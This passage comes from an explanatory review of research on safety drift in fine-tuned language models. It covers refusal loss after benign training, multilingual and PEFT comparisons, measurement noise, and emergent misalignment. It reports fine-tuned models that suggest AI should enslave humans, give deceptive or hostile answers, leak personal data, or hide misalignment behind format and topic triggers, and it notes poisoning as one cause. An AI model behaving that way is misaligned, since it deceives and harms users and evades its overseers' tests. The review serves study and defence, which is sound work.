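Fifteen of the 16 adapted models refused less than their base models, and the other did not change. Predicting a decrease every time would therefore have been correct for 15 models without using the base scores.

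The base models' refusal rates poorly predicted how much training would change them. The two Llama models started 2.2 points apart and ended 37.5 points apart after training on code. A buyer choosing a coding assistant by base refusal rate would have ranked Qwen last of the four models, but it refused the most after training on code. After training on maths, the four models kept their original order.

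The kind of data was a better guide to how far refusal rates would fall. Training on maths lowered them by 0 to 5.6 points, and training on Dolly lowered them by 26.4 to 44.2. But the drop for code ranged from 0.3 to 64.5 points, so a prediction based on the kind of data could still have been badly wrong. Seth and colleagues ran each combination only once, which makes the small differences unreliable, but chance variation between runs alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 64 points.

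In a separate case close to the hospital example, Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, one of the seven sets of requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to explain how to make illegal substances.

They then repaired some of the damage in 4.3 seconds. Their best method for this model, SafeMerge, adjusts the weights of selected layers using a safety-trained reference model. It raised the HarmBench refusal rate to 72.0% and left the exam score at 53.1%. A downstream developer who measures the drift may therefore be able to reduce it quickly.

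One of the stronger repairs raised the Llama-3.2-3B coding model's mean refusal rate from 13.6% to 99.1%, well above the base model's 78.1%. Stronger repairs need more careful checking because a rate that high could partly reflect excessive caution, which would not lower the mean.

### Customer messages and personal data

In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh tested a more realistic business use by training open chat models of up to eight billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. One version of the data included personal information, a second had it removed, and a third kept it but swapped the speakers' roles.

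The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests on a wide range of topics. The models strongly refused 42.6% of the requests on average before training, and less than 10% afterwards. Refusals declined most when the training data contained personal information. More than 10% of the answers from models trained on such data were harmful and also leaked personal details.

Some models also brought up bookings when asked philosophical questions, and those trained on personal data sometimes revealed identifying details. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks but did not reliably restore refusals.

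Refusals fell sharply on average, but the averages can't show whether the models that refused most before fine-tuning still refused most afterwards. If nearly all the models ended up close to zero, a buyer would have gained little by choosing the one with the best base score.

Removing patients' names before training would be sensible for the hospital supplier, for safety as well as confidentiality. It would not be enough by itself, because refusals also weakened in models trained on the cleaned messages.

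### The language of training and testing

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, kept the content of the training data nearly constant and changed its language. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 harmless examples modelled on Dolly and translate them into eight other languages. They used LoRA to train six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, in each language. They tested the trained models with 440 SORRY-Bench requests, both in English and in the training language.

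The table gives the share of harmful requests that each of the three smallest models complied with, so lower is safer. The researchers set LoRA's scaling factor, α/r, to either 2 or 8. Each figure after training is an average of three runs.

| Model and training language | English test: before | α/r = 2 | α/r = 8 | Test in training language: before | α/r = 2 | α/r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
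| Gemma-3-1B, English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 30.2% | 36.8% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 42.5% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | 34.5% | 42.1% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 25.3% | 13.7% |
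| Qwen3-0.6B, English | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2% | 68.6% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 47.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Hindi | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 12.6% | 4.8% |

Gemma and Llama started about four points apart on the English test and were 27 points apart after English training at the stronger setting. Qwen started as by far the most compliant of the three but was the least compliant after Hindi training at that setting. Hindi training raised Llama's compliance in Hindi slightly when α/r was 2 but cut it by nearly half when α/r was 8.

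On the English test, the base score fits the direction of change, since the very compliant Qwen model became less compliant and the other two became more compliant. But this could equally be a feature of the Qwen family. In a smaller check with models of 8 and 14 billion weights, the Qwen models again became less compliant, while Llama-3.1-8B became more compliant.

Qwen3-0.6B probably only appeared to become safer. It also answered fewer harmless requests, which Hawkins and colleagues take as a sign that its general quality was collapsing. After five passes through the data, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero across the study's models, apparently for the same reason.

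Tests in English did not detect some large changes. English training barely changed Gemma-3-4B's score on the English test, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the base model had. A Lisbon hospital that trained the model on its notes would learn little about this problem from English tests, even tests of a model trained on a translation of those notes.

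General ability was not a reliable warning sign either. In some models, compliance and scores on a short knowledge test both rose, but in Llama-3.2-1B compliance rose while those scores fell. The Irish results deserve less weight because reviewers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

### Four PEFT methods compared

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about LoRA. They trained Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on about 20,800 examples from UltraChat or UltraFeedback, two popular conversation datasets. The training methods were LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-Tuning, a variant of prompt tuning. They measured safety as the percentage of answers to the HEx-PHI requests that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to spot unsafe text, classified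 as safe.

Across 235 adapted models, the average score fell by 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The differences between methods were much larger. The next table shows average changes across the four models after five passes through UltraFeedback at a learning rate of 0.00002. The columns give three sizes for each method, measured by rank for LoRA and by the number of trained vectors for the other two.

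| Method | Smallest size | Middle size | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (rank 4, 8, 16) | +4.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Prompt tuning (20, 50, 100 vectors) | −6.3 | −8.2 | −13.2 |
| P-Tuning (20, 50, 100 vectors) | −15.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

IA3 raised the score by about one point under the same conditions. Across all the experiments, IA3's gain was statistically significant, while LoRA's narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.0587). It is therefore safer to conclude that LoRA did not reduce safety on average in this study than that LoRA improved it. The P-Tuning results also show that results can depend heavily on a setting a buyer would probably never hear about.

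Taraghi and colleagues measured fairness with multiple-choice questions such as "Who is bad at math?" A question is ambiguous when the text gives no clue to the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". Prompt tuning and P-Tuning lowered accuracy on both ambiguous and clear questions, LoRA lowered it only on ambiguous ones, and IA3 caused no significant decline. Fairness tended to deteriorate most in the demographic categories where the base models had been fairest, so a base model's good score in a category did not guarantee a good score after fine-tuning.

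The base safety scores were 93.9 for Llama, 92.1 for Gemma, 83.9 for Qwen and 55.2 for Mistral. They did not predict the changes well. Llama and Gemma started less than two points apart, but only Gemma declined significantly, and it declined in all 11 harm categories. The base scores did predict which models would be safest after adaptation. In a set of adapted models that the researchers scored with both Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4.1, the average ranking was still Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral. A gap as wide as the one between Mistral and the others can remain even after the scores change considerably, but base scores are much less useful to a buyer choosing between models that score 92 and 94.

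### Why two LoRA studies disagree

LoRA training nearly always weakened refusals in SafeTune's experiments, but it slightly raised safety on average in experiments by Taraghi and colleagues. Both groups compared each adapted model with the same model before training, so an unusual reference model doesn't explain either result.

Training strength is an unlikely explanation. Both groups used a learning rate of 0.00002, and Taraghi and colleagues found no consistent difference when they raised it to 0.001. They also scaled the LoRA update by 4, compared with 2 in SafeTune, and often trained for five passes over the data instead of one. If stronger training were the cause, their models should have gotten worse.

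The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. Mistral's developers released it without safety-specific training, so it had plenty of room to improve, and LoRA often improved it. Gemma and Qwen stayed close to their starting scores under LoRA, and Llama was the most stable of the four. If those three had not changed, Mistral would have had to gain about 20 points to produce the 4.9-point average for rank 4. SafeTune included no model released without safety-specific training. But both studies included an eight-billion-weight Llama model, and SafeTune's lost 39.9 points after training on Dolly.

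The tests also measure different things. SafeTune mostly counts refusals, while Llama Guard 2 counts any harmless answer as safe, including a vague or evasive one. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares a search for typical refusal phrases with a Llama Guard judge on 91,090 answers to harmful requests. The results differed for 9,653 answers. In 92% of these cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase but the judge rated it safe.

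One of SafeTune's seven tests, AdvBench, relies on such a phrase search. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 22.1% of the AdvBench requests and 79.5% of the HarmBench ones. The model may have declined some AdvBench requests using phrases the search did not include. But AdvBench makes up only a seventh of the mean, so even if the base model had refused every AdvBench request, that test would account for only 11.1 points of the 23.8-point fall in the mean. The average score on the other six tests must therefore have fallen too.

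The remaining possible explanation is the training data. ChatGPT wrote the UltraChat conversations, and the "chosen" answers in UltraFeedback are the ones GPT-4 scored highest for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. A model trained on such answers may learn some caution along with the style. The multilingual study gives this some support. Training on the English version of its Dolly-like examples, which Gemini wrote, hardly changed Gemma-3-4B's results on the English test, whereas the original Dolly data lowered the same model's refusal rate by 26.4 points in SafeTune.

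However, who wrote the answers can't be the whole explanation. An OpenAI model also wrote the answers in CodeAlpaca, and training on CodeAlpaca weakened refusals in most runs of the seven-model comparison. When Taraghi and colleagues trained their own four models on it, average safety fell significantly across the PEFT methods, although the results did not differ significantly from those of matching runs on conversation data.

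The disagreement probably comes from a mixture of Mistral's low starting point and the different tests and data. Researchers could separate these causes with fairly little work by scoring the SafeTune models with Llama Guard 2 on the full HEx-PHI set, then training one of them on UltraChat.

### Larger models and harms that refusal tests miss

Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, nearly all the models in these experiments had 14 billion weights or fewer, and anyone could download them. Most training runs were short, often a single pass through the data. Hawkins and colleagues found that compliance changed less in their models with 3 or 4 billion weights than in the smallest ones, but this trend may not continue up to the largest commercial models.

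Refusal is only one part of safety. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues fine-tuned open and closed models on harmless data, including emotional conversations and debugging code that prints internal values. The models began to share personal information inappropriately with other software and to carry it from one context into another, yet they still did well on standard tests of safety and ability. A hospital that tested only refusals could therefore miss the privacy failures that matter most to its patients.

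The SafeTune finance case shows something similar. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On requests designed to draw out unlawful discrimination in lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. The share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The percentages fit a test of only 24 requests, in which 8.3% would be two refusals, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. But the base model was already failing this test badly, and a lender who had run it beforehand would have had good reason to stop before fine-tuning.

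## Experiments in which narrow training changed behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful or hostile answers to harmless questions that have nothing to do with the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from the loss of refusals after harmless training because the user has not asked for anything dangerous. Most experiments that produce it use narrow, flawed training data, such as code with security holes.

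### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in a 2025 preprint, *Emergent Misalignment*, and published a later version in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks. In each example, the user asked for ordinary code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without warning the user.

According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press notice for the journal article, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it was trained to. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When users asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model.

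The 20% figure comes from eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. An automated judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better guide to how often the model gives misaligned answers.

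Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users explicitly ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. Since the second control contained the same answers as the original dataset, insecure code alone can't explain the effect. They suggested that an assistant who supplies flawed code on request can be well-meaning, while one who inserts it unasked looks malicious, and that the model learns this difference.

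In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found that training on the second control's data could also produce misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on this data, and it again gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. But when they wrapped the questions in text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording.

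### Small models and rank-1 adapters

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting that would produce the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, summarises their results. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. A 14-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers were coherent, so a general breakdown is unlikely to explain the misalignment.

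*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, using adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. The rank-1 adapter had a large scaling constant (α = 256), and its low rank did not prevent the effect.

Turner and colleagues had also reported that the adapter's direction turned sharply as the model became misaligned, which might have served as a warning during training. Rao and colleagues trained a model on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again, and saw a sharp turn only in the first round.

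### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues showed that training on data other than code can have the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for a developer to spot.

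To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They had 2.1 million features to search, and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the original and misaligned models on the same test questions and picked out 1,000 features that had become more active.
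2. They strengthened each feature in the original model to see whether it began to misbehave.
3. They weakened the most promising features in the misaligned models to see whether behaviour improved.

The feature with the strongest effect responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". In their explanation, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a character who would give it, because that is an easy way to reduce the error, but the same character also behaves badly in other ways. This could also explain why training on insecure code did so little harm when the users in the examples had asked for it.

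Two other papers support this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that training on bad advice also weakens features linked to the usual helpful assistant. Restoring one of these features brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

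These experiments are good evidence that the features help to control the behaviour, but they don't show why training produces this broad solution when a narrower one would do. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rival explanations are based on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other.

### Large differences between models

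Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They used rank-32 LoRA to train each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with the speaker ending the friendship after training on secure code, but threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

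Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly worse after insecure training in both runs, and three other models were worse in one run. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect (a correlation of 0.67), but this relationship depended mostly on models with more than 200 billion weights. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models tested significantly worse. Medical advice is closer in subject to the test's questions about harm and safety, so some of that result may reflect the training task itself.

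Domingues and colleagues dealt with this overlap by removing test questions from the same field as the training data. They used rank-32 LoRA to train eight open models on 13 flawed datasets, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, the shift is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets, with ability measured on three standard tests.

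| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

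Size made no clear difference in this experiment. That doesn't contradict the earlier correlation, because none of these models had more than 70 billion weights. Part of Ministral's high score may come from its loss of ability. The deception figures also make the change look larger than it was, since the base models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the relevant questions.

Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suspect that its unusual design is the reason, because LoRA could adapt the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. If they are right, the model might still be vulnerable to full fine-tuning. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

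In these studies, a good alignment score before fine-tuning did not prevent misalignment afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment scores dropped further during insecure-code training, even after controlling for model size. They caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning, and a model with a poor initial score also has less room to drop. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment with four mixtures of pre-training data, in which emergent misalignment appeared with all four, including the one that had produced the least misalignment before fine-tuning.

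The base model may still contain useful information that doesn't show in its answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could use it to predict alignment scores on those questions afterwards.

### Ordinary data and flawed data

Most ordinary datasets do not seem to cause emergent misalignment. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, 12 of the 13 flawed datasets had a control that paired the same prompts with good answers, and these controls produced shifts close to zero. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on legal, cybersecurity and engineering questions. They found very little change in toxicity, honesty or gender bias, although the model became slightly easier to attack. Their datasets had only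 476 to 1,131 examples.

In the OpenAI study, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real human mistakes, using vulnerable code from public projects and people's wrong answers to maths problems. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, the misalignment score was below 1% for every one of these datasets. The "toxic persona" feature was not very active in these models either. Results from artificial datasets in which every answer is wrong may therefore overestimate the risk from ordinary errors.

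In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found misaligned answers even after training on harmless data about aesthetic preferences (5.88% of coherent answers) and on scatological data (4.52%). But 282 of the aesthetic model's 1,200 answers were too incoherent to count, so some of its misaligned answers may have occurred because training had partly broken the model. Wang and colleagues suspected the same of their own models trained on human data.

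Misalignment also depends on the share of flawed examples. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. The persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

Nobody knows how often real fine-tuning data contain enough flaws of this kind. Wang and colleagues describe three ways it could happen: poor quality control, deliberate poisoning by an attacker, and training that rewards wrong answers because nobody can check them. A hospital's notes will contain scattered mistakes, but probably not thousands of answers that are all wrong in a way that looks ill-intentioned. The supplier would have more reason to worry if it bought synthetic notes from a careless source, or if one faulty template had put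 the wrong dose in a large share of the notes.

### Reversing the effect

Further training on good data can remove most of the visible misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original levels.

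Developers may also be able to stop training before misalignment appears. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with significant misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. Customers of a closed service often can't choose a checkpoint, but using a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment and kept 97.7% of its task performance. Early stopping failed for models trained on reckless medical advice, which became misaligned well before they had learned the task.

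Some of the evidence for quick recovery is weaker than it first appeared. Rao and colleagues found that 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model, and that further bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again.

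Attempts to fix misalignment can also hide it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they told the model to answer in a Python template similar to the training examples, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned, as were 31.2% of GPT-4.1's. Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o's rate with the template fell to 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without the template.

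The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

### Tests that would miss it

Tests of the base model can't reveal emergent misalignment that a later dataset will cause. GPT-4o scored 0% for misalignment before the fine-tuning that caused it. A test confined to the new application would probably miss it too. Someone checking a coding assistant would look for flaws in its code, and might find many, but would have no obvious reason to ask it about philosophy or boredom.

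Standard refusal tests are also poor at detecting this kind of misalignment. Rao and colleagues tested their misaligned models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and saw no strong signal. They concluded that the misalignment mainly appears as harmful answers to harmless questions.

The eight questions from the original study can miss large changes. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on those questions, yet their shift in discrimination was 0.18. Models trained on one set of wrong maths answers also averaged 0.00, with a shift of 0.31 in deception. Across all 104 adapted models, the eight-question score correlated strongly with the average shift (0.84), so it is useful as a rough measure of the size of the change but much less useful for identifying which behaviours changed.

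A better test would ask both the base and adapted models a wide range of harmless questions, using the finished product's own instructions and format. For the hospital note-writer, that means asking about money, relationships and power inside the template that normally holds a doctor's rough notes. The results would matter most to the hospital that opens the model to patients at night, because patients can type whatever they like.

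## How reliable the before-and-after measurements are

Most of the evidence that fine-tuning weakens safety comes from comparing a model's scores before and after training. Some of the reported drift could come from the testing itself. Chance alone can make two scores differ, and an automated judge may grade the fine-tuned model's answers differently just because their style has changed. Repeating the experiment averages out chance variation, but it doesn't correct errors the judge makes every time.

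### The same experiment with different seeds

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In fine-tuning, it typically sets the order of the training examples and the random starting values in LoRA's matrix A, so two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds can produce different weights. The model's answers can also vary at random, depending on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, but at 0.7 it may answer the same question differently each time.

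In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues measured both effects. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and on Alpaca, with 14,624 examples from each. They repeated every run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs (passes through the data). Including some control runs, this produced 150 adapted models, which they tested on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests.

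The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the size of the rise was unstable. In the most extreme case, after four epochs on Dolly, Llama scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Scores also varied across five tests of the same model at temperature 0.7, generally more for fine-tuned models than for base models. Asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user on one attempt and produced a xenophobic tirade on another.

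The mechanics of LoRA training and compressed weights can't explain most of the rise in harmfulness, which counts against one version of the sceptic's objection. In a control experiment, the researchers had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then trained it on those answers. Its harmfulness ended up only slightly above the base model's.

The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pre-trained checkpoints. If the team fine-tuned those, the size of the rise is weaker evidence about safety-trained chat models. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the resulting models were instead safer on average than the base model. OpenAI's log showed that the company checked each model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training,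 which would hide the effect of the training.

Chat models also respond inconsistently without further fine-tuning. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four chat models, 20 times each, with different seeds and temperatures. A judge classed each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and its verdict varied on 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, the verdict varied on 5% to 12%, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips and inconsistency in the judge. These changes partly cancel out in an average, so a model's overall refusal rate is steadier than its response to any one request.

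Seeds affect ordinary tasks too. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), models trained with five different seeds gave consistent answers to about 95% of the questions on one reading test, but to only 72% on a test of whether one sentence implies another.

### How many prompts and how many seeds

A worked example shows how much uncertainty to expect. All its numbers are invented. Suppose the hospital supplier sends 100 harmful requests to the chat model, which refuses 90. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error is

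SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 84% to 96%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found in simulations that such intervals are too narrow for small tests. With 100 questions, they contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If the model refused all 100 requests, the formula would give an interval of zero width, wrongly implying certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 83% to 94% in this example and from 96.3% to 100% if the model refuses every request.

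After fine-tuning, the note-writer refuses 85 of the same 100 requests. It now complies with eight that the chat model refused, and refuses three that the chat model answered. Comparing the models prompt by prompt reduces the uncertainty, because both faced the same easy and hard requests. The standard error of the change is

SE = √((0.11 − 0.05²)/100) ≈ 0.033

where 0.11 is the share of prompts on which the models differed. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 1, so the supplier can't rule out that nothing changed. The same pattern on 1,000 prompts would give a fall of between 3 and 7 points.

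These formulas assume the prompts are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that a model's score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The standard correction multiplies the interval's width by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between them. If the supplier had written its 100 requests from ten templates with ρ = 0.2, the interval would be about 1.7 times as wide.

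More prompts give a better measurement of one note-writer, but they don't show what another training run would produce. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ of 4 points. The supplier wants a 90% chance of detecting an average fall δ of 5 points at the 5% significance level. If it already knows the base model's score on these prompts, it needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 10.5 × 16/25 ≈ 6.7

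training runs. That means seven, or about nine once it allows for having to estimate σ from the same runs. To detect a 5-point difference between two ways of fine-tuning, it would need about 14 runs of each, because both averages are uncertain. Halving σ would cut these numbers to about a quarter.

A standard deviation of 4 points is realistic for a noisy case. The most extreme result for Llama, a 9-point range among five runs, suggests about that much. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, reports a standard deviation of about 4.4 points of accuracy between LoRA runs on a 35-billion-weight model. With that much variation, the researchers could not distinguish the effect of any change they tried in data or method from noise. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per condition to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect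 a 3.2-point effect. They ran three seeds, so their estimate of the standard deviation is rough.

### Training length and the choice of test

Some differences between studies come from settings that actually change the model. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness after training on selected harmless examples rose with the learning rate and then levelled off. Harmfulness also peaked at about 50 to 100 examples and declined with more. Two careful teams could therefore report very different drift from the same model and dataset.

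In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose training settings as a developer would, by how well the model does its new task. They used LoRA to fine-tune four chat models on Alpaca and on four datasets with checkable answers. After each of five epochs, they measured accuracy on the new task and sent the models 1,840 harmful requests from four collections. An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, decided which answers were harmful.

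Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, while accuracy improved throughout in nearly every case. A study that stopped after one epoch could therefore report more drift than a developer would see after training until the product worked best. The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge flagged as harmful for the most accurate LoRA model on each task.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
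|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School maths | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The two highest figures, 48.7 and 35.8, probably come mostly from judging errors. Models trained on multiple-choice science learned to reply with a single letter, and some did the same for harmful requests. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, or how improbable the text is according to a language model, to catch answers that don't make sense. Such answers can also make a model look safer, as probably happened with Qwen3-0.6B in the multilingual experiments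 by Hawkins and colleagues.

Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level with further epochs. Their learning rate was a tenth as high, which could explain some of the disagreement. So could the difference in judges, since theirs counted compliance while Llama Guard flags harmful content. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall.

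The choice of test requests can also reverse a result. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than its base model on the SORRY-Bench requests but less safe on another of the four collections, even though the same judge scored both. Khan and colleagues saw similar contradictions between tests in their study of 100 models.

### When a judge treats the two models differently

It is tempting to assume that a judge's mistakes cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows when they don't. Let θ be the true share of harmful answers, q₁ the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and q₀ the share of harmless answers that it passes. The judge then flags a share

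p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

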